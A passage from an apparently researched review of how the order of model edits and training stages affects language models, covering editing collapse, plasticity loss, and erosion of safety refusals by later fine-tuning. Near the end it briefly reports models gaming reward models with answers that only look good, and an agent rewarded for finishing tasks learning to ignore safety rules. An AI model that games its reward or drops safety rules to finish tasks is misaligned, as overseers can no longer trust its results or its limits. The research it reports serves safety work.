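Keys overlap most when two edits concern the same subject. ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject alone, so "James plays for" and "James is a citizen of" have practically the same key. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduces S²RKE, a benchmark for this case with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject. CounterFact, a widely used set of invented facts for testing editors, averages only 1.1, so tests that use it would mostly miss the problem.

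In a pilot experiment, Duan and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, making one, two or three edits per subject while keeping the total number of edits the same. The more edits each subject had, the fewer edits worked overall. Answers about neighbouring subjects and the model's general fluency stayed about the same, so the edits failed without the model as a whole breaking down.

They then ran sequences of edits in which the first and last concerned either the same subject or different ones, repeating each test 30 times with different facts. The first edit scored much lower when the last one had the same subject. A further test with only two edits confirmed the link with keys. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded significantly less often.

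One value could in principle store two facts about James. But when ROME searches for the second value, it penalizes changes only to what the model predicts after "James is a", and it has no term for preserving the first edited fact.

MEMIT also did worse with shared subjects when it made all the edits at once, so order can't be the whole explanation. If two edits have identical keys but different target values, W would have to give two outputs for one input, so MEMIT can only compromise between them. The facts are compatible, since James can play for one team and be a citizen of any country, but the editor has turned them into contradictory fixes, and applying them jointly doesn't remove the contradiction.

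Fine-tuning and two other methods were much less sensitive to shared subjects, though they were also less effective editors overall.

### Losing a fix and losing the model

An edit can also fail at the end of a sequence because the whole model has stopped working, even if the edit didn't conflict with any particular later one. This happened in early tests of large-scale editing, when Meng and colleagues used ROME to apply 10,000 edits to GPT-J one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer to 21.0% of the questions, down from 26.4% before any editing, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. MEMIT stored all 10,000 facts together and scored 96.7% on the edits and 26.6% on the unrelated questions, but it is a different method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing one at a time.

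Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, ran a more demanding test. Earlier evaluations usually fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut the answer off at the correct length, and under those conditions the editing methods succeeded around 96% of the time. When Yang and colleagues let the model write its whole answer unaided, average success after a single edit was 38.5% on Llama-2, a 7-billion-weight chat model. They then made 1,000 edits in sequence.

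| Method | Success after one edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND (a second network computes the edit) | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE (extra memory module) | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE (extra memory module) | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% |

The single-edit figures come from a larger set of questions, so small differences between the columns mean little. Success after 1,000 edits averaged 9.3% across all the methods and three models.

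The methods behind that average failed in different ways. ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their edits and nearly every unrelated answer, which suggests general collapse. Fine-tuning kept most of its edits but ruined the answers to unrelated questions. GRACE did just as badly after one edit, so its low score is not due to editing in sequence. A developer who looked only at the edited facts would have chosen fine-tuning and might not have noticed the damage to other answers.

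To track the decline, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 100 edits to a newer model, Llama-3, in five batches of 20, and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but got sharply worse as more were added, so later edits were undoing earlier ones. Later batches also worked less well from the start, so earlier edits were making new ones harder to add.

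How well a joint fix works depends on the method used to compute it. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch. Fine-tuning did best with one edit at a time and got much worse as batches grew. Neither method reached 30% on Llama-3 after 1,000 edits at any batch size.

Comparing the oldest and newest edits in the final model also separates forgetting from collapse. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in a model that handles both images and text. With three methods that retrain some of the model's weights, the latest quarter of the edits scored considerably higher than the earliest quarter, as expected from forgetting. With WISE, both quarters scored about equally badly. Scores for two of the retraining methods still fell to nearly zero after 250 edits, so forgetting doesn't rule out collapse.

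*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, a 2024 paper, found that models edited one fact at a time first lost earlier edits gradually and then broke down abruptly, sometimes after a single further edit. Models edited with MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as those edited with ROME. MEMIT's gentler formula may explain this, although spreading the change over several layers may also have helped.

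Early edits don't always disappear, even with ROME. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied ROME to a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. After 100 sequential edits, about 99% still worked, though success was lower on reworded questions, at 84% to 90%. That is far fewer edits than the 1,000 Yang and colleagues used, but ROME has done much worse after 100 edits elsewhere. When Wang and Li tested it on Llama-2 in *LEMoE* (2024), only 23% of the edits worked at that point. The tests differ, so the type of model may not explain the whole gap.

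### Changing the order of the edits

These experiments show that later edits can damage earlier ones, but nearly all of them used a single order. Wang and Li are among the few who applied the same edits in many different orders. Their editor adds four small expert networks beside one layer of Llama-2, and a router that sends each input to one of them. All four experts keep training as new edits arrive. The editor made ten edits at each of 100 steps, and almost all of them worked at first. By the end, only about 60% still worked, and some of the earliest were almost entirely lost.

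In the shuffling test, Wang and Li applied edits in ten steps of either 10 or 100 and ran 100 random orders at each size. The share of edits that worked at the end varied by more than 20 percentage points between orders. With 10 edits per step, it ranged from about 30% to 90%.

These are differences between the best and worst of 100 runs, so two typical orders would differ by much less. If the scores followed a bell curve, the full range would be about five standard deviations, so a range of 60 points would mean a standard deviation of about 12 points, and a range of 20 would mean about 4. A standard deviation of 4 points is no larger than the variation between seeds that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured in their Greek-language model. Wang and Li compared shuffled orders with one another, not with repeated runs of a single order, so some of their spread could be seed noise, though 60 points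 seems too much to explain that way.

Shuffling also changed which edits shared a batch. Wang and Li found that results were better when edits in the same batch were similar and different batches were dissimilar, and they then grouped edits that way. At least part of what they call order sensitivity is therefore an effect of grouping.

The router is another reason not to generalise from this editor. At test time, it often sent a question to a different expert from the one that had learned the answer, and did so far more after sequential editing than after a joint fix. An edit could therefore fail even if its expert still stored the right answer. ROME and MEMIT have no router, so their order effects could be larger or smaller.

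*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tested the same edits in three orders, two of them sorted by difficulty. With the editor MEMIT, the best and worst orders were 34 points apart after 300 edits. With AlphaEdit, a related editor that confines changes to a null space, they were 28 points apart after 1,500 edits. But the model eventually collapsed in every order, and order only changed how soon. MEMIT's scores had all fallen to about 50 by 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's were between 50 and 53 by 4,000. The paper's method for controlling the size of edits cut the gaps to 0.4 points for MEMIT and 2.8 for AlphaEdit, so most of the order effect in these tests probably came from the timing of the collapse.

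Order made little difference in one multilingual experiment. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) shuffled the order of the languages three times and got results comparable to those from the original order. Three shuffles could easily miss a bad order, but null-space editing should make order matter little.

*Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed pairs of facts from three small language models in both orders and measured the distance between the two sets of final weights, relative to the size of the edit. For a pair of facts with related meanings, the distance was between 0.81 and 1.00, so swapping the order changed the weights almost as much as the edit itself did. For an unrelated pair, it was between 0.47 and 0.68.

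Swapping the order of the cuts also affected a fact that neither cut had targeted. After cuts targeting facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, one model's loss on a fact about the Colosseum was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other, which correspond to probabilities of roughly 43% and 0.15%. This is a single case from a small study, but a test of only the two targeted facts would have missed it.

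### When a later fix needs an earlier one

Later edits can also build on earlier ones. If a developer changes a model's answer about who the British prime minister is from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that makes the main edit first, looks up related facts in a database, and then makes further edits such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty".

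One experiment used MEMIT to edit GPT-J, then tested the model on questions that require combining several facts. With the main edit alone, the model answered 8.1% of the questions correctly. Computing the main and related edits in parallel raised this to 12.6%, and making the related edits after the main edit raised it to 14.5%. When the model reasoned step by step, the parallel version scored 12.7% and the sequential version 17.0%. The standard errors were about 0.6 points, so the sequential version's advantage is fairly clear with step-by-step reasoning and less certain without it.

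Markowitz and colleagues suggest that parallel edits change the wrong association. MEMIT computes each edit from the model's current state. If the model still links the prime minister to Johnson, an edit to the prime minister's spouse may change what it associates with Johnson instead of strengthening the link to Sunak. The linear theory has no equivalent, because it sets the required output for each input in advance, regardless of which other fixes the model has already received.

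The experiment compared sequential edits with parallel ones and didn't test making the related edits first. If the explanation is right, that order should cause the same problem, since the model would again learn about the spouse while it still had the wrong prime minister.

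## Do early fixes constrain later ones?

Later fixes can damage earlier ones, but an early fix can also make later ones harder or easier to add, in four main ways. It can use up directions in which the weights are free to move, or reduce the network's ability to learn. In reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own training data, an early fix can change what that data contains. It can also give an editing program information that makes later edits more stable.

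### Running out of free directions

Suppose a developer sets w₁ to 1 in the two-weight model as fix A, then protects that fix by allowing only changes that keep the output for A's input the same. Only w₂ can then change. Fix B needs an output of 4 for the input (1, 1), so w₂ rises from 0 to 3. Without the protection, B would have added 1.5 to each weight, a change of length 2.1. Protecting A increases that length to 3, which is about 40% larger.

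Fixing B while protecting A requires a much larger weight change when the two inputs are similar. If B's input were (1, 0.1), w₂ would have to rise to 30, about ten times the change B would need without the protection. The output for the unrelated input (0, 1) would also rise from 0 to 30. Once the developer protects both A and B, neither weight can change, so they can't make a third fix.

A layer in a language model typically takes in thousands of numbers, so it has room for many more protected fixes. But each fix still leaves one fewer direction for later fixes, unless its input is a linear combination of earlier inputs, and fixes from different domains may have to share the same null space.

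### Loss of plasticity

A network can become harder to fix even if nobody protects the earlier fixes, because its ability to learn new material can decline. This decline is called *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, which affects old material.

Psychology researchers showed the effect in neural networks around 2000. Reinforcement-learning researchers later found that early learning could harm later learning, and called this "primacy bias", as *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) notes. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect most systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, such as cats and houses, then repeated this with thousands of new pairs. The later pairs were no harder than the early ones. The network classified up to 88% of test images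 correctly on early pairs, but by the 2,000th pair it did little or no better than a linear network, which can learn only very simple rules.

In another experiment, the team taught a classifier 100 image classes, adding five at a time while continuing to train it on the old ones. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The classifier's earlier training helped at first, but its accuracy began to suffer after about 40 classes, and by 100 classes it was 5% less accurate than the fresh network.

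The decline was worse in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant got better at walking for about the first 3 million steps of training, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although the task had not changed.

In the networks that lost plasticity, many units became almost inactive. Pulling the weights towards zero during training often helped. The most reliable remedy was *continual backpropagation*, which keeps giving new random weights to a small share of the least-used units. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimiser, made the problem worse.

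Dohare and colleagues used fairly small networks, because such long experiments would have cost too much with large language models. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

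In the larger models, practice on other languages helped with Vietnamese at first. Eventually, though, every model began to learn it more slowly. The two smallest began to decline right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights did so after the seventh. The number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of only about 1.8. The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so abrupt changes of task can't be the whole cause. The team measured the size of the weights, the share of inactive units and the behaviour of the attention layers, but none of these tracked the decline in every model.

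Many fixes use far less data than even one of these tasks, so a series of small fixes probably won't exhaust a model's plasticity. But pretraining data also counts toward the limit. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and OLMo-2-1B, which is about that size, was trained on roughly 4 trillion. Some models may therefore have lost a little plasticity before anyone fixes them. This is an extrapolation from smaller models, and the measured effect was so small that differences between the training languages often hid it.

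### Good scores that mislead

Too much supervised fine-tuning can limit a model's later progress. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes through the data, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The 32-pass version started slightly ahead, averaging 10.0% against 9.1% on maths and general tests, but finished behind, at 14.9% against 17.0%.

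One likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own responses. Liu and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an *advantage*:

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If every response in the group is right, or every one is wrong, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others.

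The 32-pass version was very confident in its answers. Its entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the 2-pass version. A model that keeps writing the same answer produces more groups that it can't learn from.

The extra fine-tuning also made the 32-pass version's weights move less during reinforcement learning, even though its gradients were larger. To restore the model's ability to learn, Liu and colleagues set every weight halfway between its original and fine-tuned values, then reset the neurons that contributed most to the overconfident predictions. These changes lowered the model's score to 5.4%, the worst of any version before reinforcement learning, but after reinforcement learning it scored 17.5%, the best in the main comparison.

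Thirty-two passes is an extreme amount of fine-tuning. The effect was also weaker in a second model, Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools. The moderately trained version finished at 53.8% and the overtrained one at 52.5%, though the overtrained one did better on one of the two tool-use tests.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found similar mismatches in a much larger study. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion weights with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores. Before reinforcement learning, models given eight passes through the fine-tuning data scored better than those given two, but after it they scored worse. Training on only the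 shortest solutions also raised early scores quickly, but often led to a worse final model than training on solutions of varied length.

Early scores still helped predict final scores. Among the Llama models that differed in their amount of fine-tuning, the rank correlation between the two was 0.75. The loss on held-out solutions and *Pass@64*, the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct, predicted the final ranking better, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95 respectively.

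For example, suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first model's ordinary score is 10 points higher, but GRPO can't improve it because every group of responses is entirely right or entirely wrong. The second model's Pass@64 is almost 100%, so GRPO has correct answers to reinforce on every problem.

### Swapping whole training stages

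Liu, Kang and their colleagues mostly varied the kind or amount of early training and kept the stages in the same order. Acikgoz and colleagues also changed the order. They trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and *on-policy distillation*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses, and training moves its probability for each token closer to a teacher model's. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks and one science benchmark.

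| Training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Distillation only | 29.2% |
| Short supervised fine-tuning, then distillation | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 38.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, then distillation | 28.4% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 38.5–43.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 33.4–36.8% |

The ranges come from starting the second stage at different points in the first, not from repeated seeds.

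Distillation followed by reinforcement learning finished at least 10 points above the reverse order. However, the first stage always used one set of maths problems and the second stage another, so swapping the methods also swapped their training data. The gap might be different if each method kept the same data in both orders.

Even so, reinforcement learning followed by distillation clearly went badly. Reinforcement learning raised the student's accuracy from 18.9% to 38.5%, close to the teacher's 42.1%, but the student's predictions were still quite different from the teacher's. Distillation brought the predictions closer but undid about half of the accuracy gain, leaving the final score slightly below the result of distillation alone.

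Applying reinforcement learning to the teacher had the opposite effect. It raised the teacher's accuracy to about 57%. A student distilled from that teacher reached 42.2%, or 43.8% with a short round of supervised fine-tuning before distillation.

The team also compared distillation with supervised fine-tuning as preparation for reinforcement learning. The two kinds of checkpoint started with similar accuracy, with the fine-tuned ones slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of reinforcement learning, every distilled checkpoint was more accurate than every fine-tuned one. Overconfidence doesn't explain this gap, because the two groups' entropy ranges overlapped and some fine-tuned checkpoints with higher entropy still finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation is better preparation because, like reinforcement learning, it trains the student on its own responses.

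The best result came from switching from distillation to reinforcement learning after 50 steps, when the student's accuracy peaked. Students that switched later had already started to lose accuracy, and they finished at 38.5% to 40.8%.

### What the last pretraining data leaves behind

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran a cleaner test of order in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took OLMo-2-1B from early in its pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and continued training six separate copies, each on 500 million tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web pages, filtered web pages, maths, synthetic educational material, discussions of norms and AI behaviour, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

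All six branches then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. The branches next had identical preference optimisation for helpfulness, which made them refuse less often as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text branch but by only 24.0 in the safety-text branch.

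The same thing happened when Lu and colleagues replaced preference optimisation with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task, which was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text branch and by 6.1 points in the safety-text branch.

The discussions of norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the safety-text branch probably wasn't just repeating phrases from its pretraining.

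To test order directly, the team trained two more branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each branch lost during preference optimisation, averaged over three seeds.

| Refusal test | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 34.8 | 50.7 |

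Both branches were trained on the same text in the same amounts, so only the order differed, and it made an average difference of 15 points. When the safety text came first, the web text that followed removed most of the protection the safety text had provided.

The protection also shrank as the amount of earlier pretraining grew. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens amounted to 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% and about 0.5 points at 0.0125%. The 3.0-point figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, but the same amount of text would probably give very little protection at the end of a modern pretraining run.

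The safety-text branch also refused more harmless requests and scored 0.9 points lower on general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a broad tendency to refuse, which doesn't necessarily make the model safer.

### Early edits that help later ones

In model editing, whether earlier edits constrain later ones seems to depend on the editing method. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with MEMIT, later batches of edits worked less well from the start. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found the opposite with some newer editors. The second half of a sequence of edits worked better when applied after the first half than when applied alone to an unedited model.

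These editors share a technique called *lifelong normalisation*. For each edit, the editor computes a gradient v, a list of numbers describing how a layer's output should change. It then calculates

ṽ = (v − m) / σ,

where m and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of all such gradients so far. The editor uses ṽ to work out the change in weights.

Subtracting the mean removes whatever the edits have in common. For example, two unrelated edits might have the gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). The cosine between them is 0.99, so thousands of edits like these would keep pushing the model the same way. If the shared part, (10, 0, 0), is known, subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles and interfere much less. Dividing by σ then keeps any one part of the gradient from dominating because of its scale.

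The editor can estimate m and σ only from the edits it has processed. Early in a sequence the estimates are poor, so some of the shared push remains. Each new batch improves the estimates, which makes the updates steadier. Steadier updates change the model less, so the next batch of gradients resembles the previous ones and the estimates stay accurate.

Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the error in the mean shrinks towards zero and updates for unrelated edits become orthogonal on average. One assumption is that the distribution of gradients settles quickly enough as editing continues. They couldn't check this directly, but their running estimates did settle.

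Normalisation made a large difference in practice. After the team's editor, StableEdit, made roughly 20,000 edits to Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, the model scored 78.9% on the edited facts. Without normalisation, it scored 39.1%, the same as the unedited model. Its scores on unrelated facts also matched the unedited model's, so the edits had apparently done almost nothing, rather than breaking the model.

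The early edits may help mainly because the editor records statistics from them, rather than because they change the model. StableEdit starts with a warm-up round of edits, and skipping it lowered the score by 1.9 points. In another test, warming up with medical facts worked about as well as using facts similar to the later edits. If the benefit comes mostly from the recorded statistics, a developer who switched to a different editor could lose it.

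The benefit also has limits, since StableEdit's score on Mistral was lower after 500,000 edits (74.5%) than after the shorter sequence. But MEMIT declined much faster, scoring zero on the same model after the shorter sequence.

### Does the trace fade?

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that how much later training erases the effects of order depends on the type of training. Training on web text removed most of the safety text's protection, but supervised fine-tuning left enough of it to affect the next stage. A developer therefore may not be able to apply fixes in any order and rely on a shared final round of training to remove the differences. The order of earlier training can also affect the result when a developer later tries to remove data.

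In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) tested how long a trace of early training can last, using 20 pairs of small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, using the same examples in the same sequence.

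Within 10,000 updates, 16 of the 20 pairs matched in behaviour, meaning both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 points of each other. The two networks in a matched pair still gave different answers for about 3.1% of images.

After 10,000 updates, networks trained in the two different orders disagreed on an average of 2.7% of images, which is close to the maximum possible. Average accuracy was 98.6% for one order and 98.5% for the other. Two networks can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so even if they never made a mistake on the same image, they would disagree on about 2.9% of images. The two orders therefore led to almost entirely different mistakes.

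The networks also differed internally. Mutlu compared two of their layers using a score that is 0 when the layers represent the images in equivalent ways, and the matched pairs averaged 0.139. Mutlu trained five pairs for longer, and they averaged 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000. Five pairs are too few to show that the difference was growing, but it wasn't fading. A version of the experiment with upright and rotated digits gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on the two tasks having different labels.

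These hidden differences slightly affected new learning. Mutlu froze each network and trained a new final layer on it. With 50 examples of each digit, the networks first trained on digits 0 to 4 scored 0.6 points higher on average, but with 500 examples, networks trained in either order scored practically the same.

Inactive units may be part of why the trace lasts. In the original networks, a unit stops learning from an example when its input is negative. Mutlu tried a variant called LeakyReLU, which lets such units keep learning a little. With this variant, the internal difference after 50,000 updates was smaller in all five pairs tested, averaging 0.115 instead of 0.155, and disagreement was 1.4% instead of 2.6%.

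The experiment shows that the effect of order can persist through a long period of shared training, but not that this effect is larger than that of chance. Mutlu didn't measure how much two networks differ when they learn the digits in the same order but with different shuffles. In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, changing a single weight at the start was enough to make two classifiers diverge, so reversing the tasks may matter no more than any other early disturbance. The effect may also be weaker in pretrained models, which are much more stable than Mutlu's freshly initialised networks.

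## Should safety training come before or after other training?

Safety training is often one of several post-training stages, and later stages can weaken its effects even when they have nothing to do with safety. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, for example, teaching a model to find greatest common divisors made it refuse fewer harmful requests. Putting safety training last avoids this problem but could damage skills the model has just learned.

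### Safety tasks and capability tasks in both orders

In 2024, researchers tested both orders in an experiment on *chained tuning*, or fine-tuning a model on one task and then on another. They used three safety tasks and three capability tasks. In the first safety task, the model judged whether a statement about a minority group was toxic. In the second, it answered questions designed to expose social bias, such as whether rich or poor people in a neighbourhood use drugs, where the right answer may be that nobody can tell. In the third, it learned to respond gracefully to people who objected to something unsafe it had said. The capability tasks were short questions on school science and common sense. Five of the six training sets had about 2,240 examples each.

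The researchers trained models on safety and a capability, one after the other, and measured how much the score on the first fell after the model learned the second. The score fell more when safety came first.

This compares the safety lost in one order with the capability lost in the other, which isn't quite the comparison a developer needs. Whichever task comes last will usually look better, as in the two-weight model. But the relative size of the two losses is still useful. If they were equal, changing the order would only trade one for the other. Since the safety loss was larger, putting safety last should do less damage overall, provided that a point on a toxicity test matters as much as a point on a science test.

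How much a model forgets seems to depend partly on the shape of the loss after the first task. If later training moves the weights a distance d from a minimum, in a direction where the curvature is λ, the first task's loss rises by about ½λd², so the same movement raises the loss more when the minimum is sharp. The researchers estimated the largest curvature after the first task and found that it explained a significant share of the forgetting.

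The researchers also looked for *biased forgetting*, where a model loses more of its safety training for some groups of people than for others. The toxicity task covered 13 minority groups, and the bias task covered nine characteristics, such as age and religion. Models repeatedly forgot more than average for some groups, whichever capability task came second. A model's average safety score could therefore look acceptable even if it had become much worse at recognising abuse of one group.

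The experiment used mostly multiple-choice questions. Some of the safety and capability tasks had the same format, which may have affected how much the tasks interfered with each other. It also tested whether models could judge or discuss harmful content, which is different from refusing to produce it.

In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), Zhang, He and colleagues fine-tuned three newer chat models on ordinary tasks with no harmful content, then measured the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse.

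| Model | Before fine-tuning | After database queries | After maths problems | After summarising conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 1.5% | 18.5% | 7.6% | 30.9% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 23.6% | 34.5% | 29.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 12.1% | 27.0% | 14.5% | 33.9% |

Every model became less safe after every task. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, went from 0% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on database queries. The damage depended heavily on the task, and maths did the least in all three smaller models. These results support the 2024 finding that safety training is fragile when it comes first. They don't show whether it is more fragile than other abilities, because Zhang and colleagues didn't test the opposite order.

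### Swapping the last two stages

Post-training also affects which opinions a model favours. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO in both orders. DPO learns from fixed pairs of answers, while GRPO learns from the model's own answers.

The training data came from survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed. Liu and colleagues controlled how often the training data favoured each group's majority answer, then measured how often the trained model sided with each group. They called it *amplification* when the model was more one-sided than its training data. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 80% of the questions, the amplification is 10 percentage points.

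The table shows average amplification over three models and three pairs of groups, on questions whose content the training covered.

| Stages after supervised fine-tuning | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 points |
| DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 points |
| DPO only | 16.5 points |
| GRPO only | 8.9 points |

The two orders differed by 8.5 points on average, and the model trained with DPO last was more one-sided in eight of the nine comparisons.

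However, only the final stage used one-sided data, while the earlier stages used an even split. Swapping DPO and GRPO therefore also changed which method was used on the one-sided data. This probably explains most of the gap. Even with only one stage after supervised fine-tuning, and so nothing to swap, DPO amplified the imbalance by nearly 8 points more than GRPO did. A cleaner test would use the same one-sided data in both stages.

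The gap also depended on how Liu and colleagues measured opinions. On questions the training hadn't covered, neither order amplified the imbalance on average, and the two orders were only about 1.4 points apart. Liu and colleagues caution that the training paths may rank differently if the score is based on the model's full spread of probabilities instead of its top answer.

They suggest that DPO had made the model so confident that GRPO had little signal to train on, which is probably also what held back the 32-pass maths model. If so, the amplification in the second row may be low because the model learned less in the last stage, so it doesn't show that DPO followed by GRPO is a fairer procedure.

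A second experiment tested whether the last stage could remove a political preference that the earlier stages had taught. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of each of the three models, ranging from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, and tried 11 mixtures of answers in the final stage. When GRPO came last, after DPO, no mixture made the model neutral in 17 of the 33 cases, compared with 10 when DPO came last. But the better order depended on the model. Finishing with GRPO failed more often for OLMo (8 cases against 0) and slightly more often for Llama (4 against 3), while finishing with DPO failed more often for Qwen (7 against 5).

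A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture of answers worked in all 33 cases. This was an easier test, because those models had received only one earlier stage of one-sided training instead of two. Even so, a developer who wants a last stage to override earlier behaviour should probably pay as much attention to the training method as to the order.

A preference may return after training has removed it. Liu and colleagues took models that had been through three stages of training and fine-tuned them further on the opposing party's answers. Models that had favoured one party throughout changed 25% to 28% of the answers on which they had agreed with that party. Models whose later training had reversed their original preference changed 62% to 83%. The gap was smaller after two stages, with changes of 20% to 26% in the consistent models and 35% to 37% in the reversed ones.

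Some of this gap could come from differences in how strong the final preferences were, since the comparison grouped all models that sided with a party more than 60% of the time. But if safety training works the same way, a late stage that has to reverse bad behaviour will be easier to undo than one that reinforces good behaviour the model already has. That would be a reason to include some safety training early, even if more comes at the end.

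### Two recommended orders

Developers who publish their training methods disagree about when to do preference training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a model with 106 billion weights in eight stages. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, and then three stages of training on tool use. The last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate *reward model*, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores the model's responses.

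Chang and colleagues mainly ordered training by how hard each reward is to game, starting with the hardest. A program can check whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests, so a model can't easily earn those rewards without solving the problem. A reward model is easier to game because it may give a high score to an answer that only looks good, so they put RLHF, which uses one, last. Instruction following was an exception. It also relied on a model as judge, but it came early because the model being trained was already good at it and had little room to game the judge.

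Running RLHF last may help because no later stage would build on any bad habits it teaches. That is more plausible than its proponents' claim that this order reduces the time spent optimising a gameable reward, because the RLHF stage could last just as long anywhere in the sequence.

RLHF was also the first stage in which the model's final responses were checked for harm or incoherence. It raised the model's win rate on difficult prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. Scores on the other tests the team monitored during this stage moved by at most 1.3 points, so a final preference stage doesn't have to damage earlier skills. But when the team first tried the same set of prompts without removing faulty examples, the model got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. The published results don't include a test of harmful requests, so it's unclear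 how much safer the last stage made the model.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends the opposite order for an agent that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. The agent first learns from good examples, then goes through DPO, and finishes with reinforcement learning that rewards it for completing tasks. The DPO stage uses pairs of actions taken at the same point in a task, one that passed an automatic safety check and one that failed. For example, if the user wants a request marked as high priority, setting it to high passes and setting it to low fails.

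Verma gives two reasons for this order. First, supervised fine-tuning is stable and takes little compute, while reinforcement learning is fragile and takes a lot, so the model should learn as much as possible in the less demanding stages before reinforcement learning begins. Second, preference and safety training should come before the final stage because a model rewarded for finishing tasks may otherwise learn to ignore a safety rule if that helps it finish more of them.

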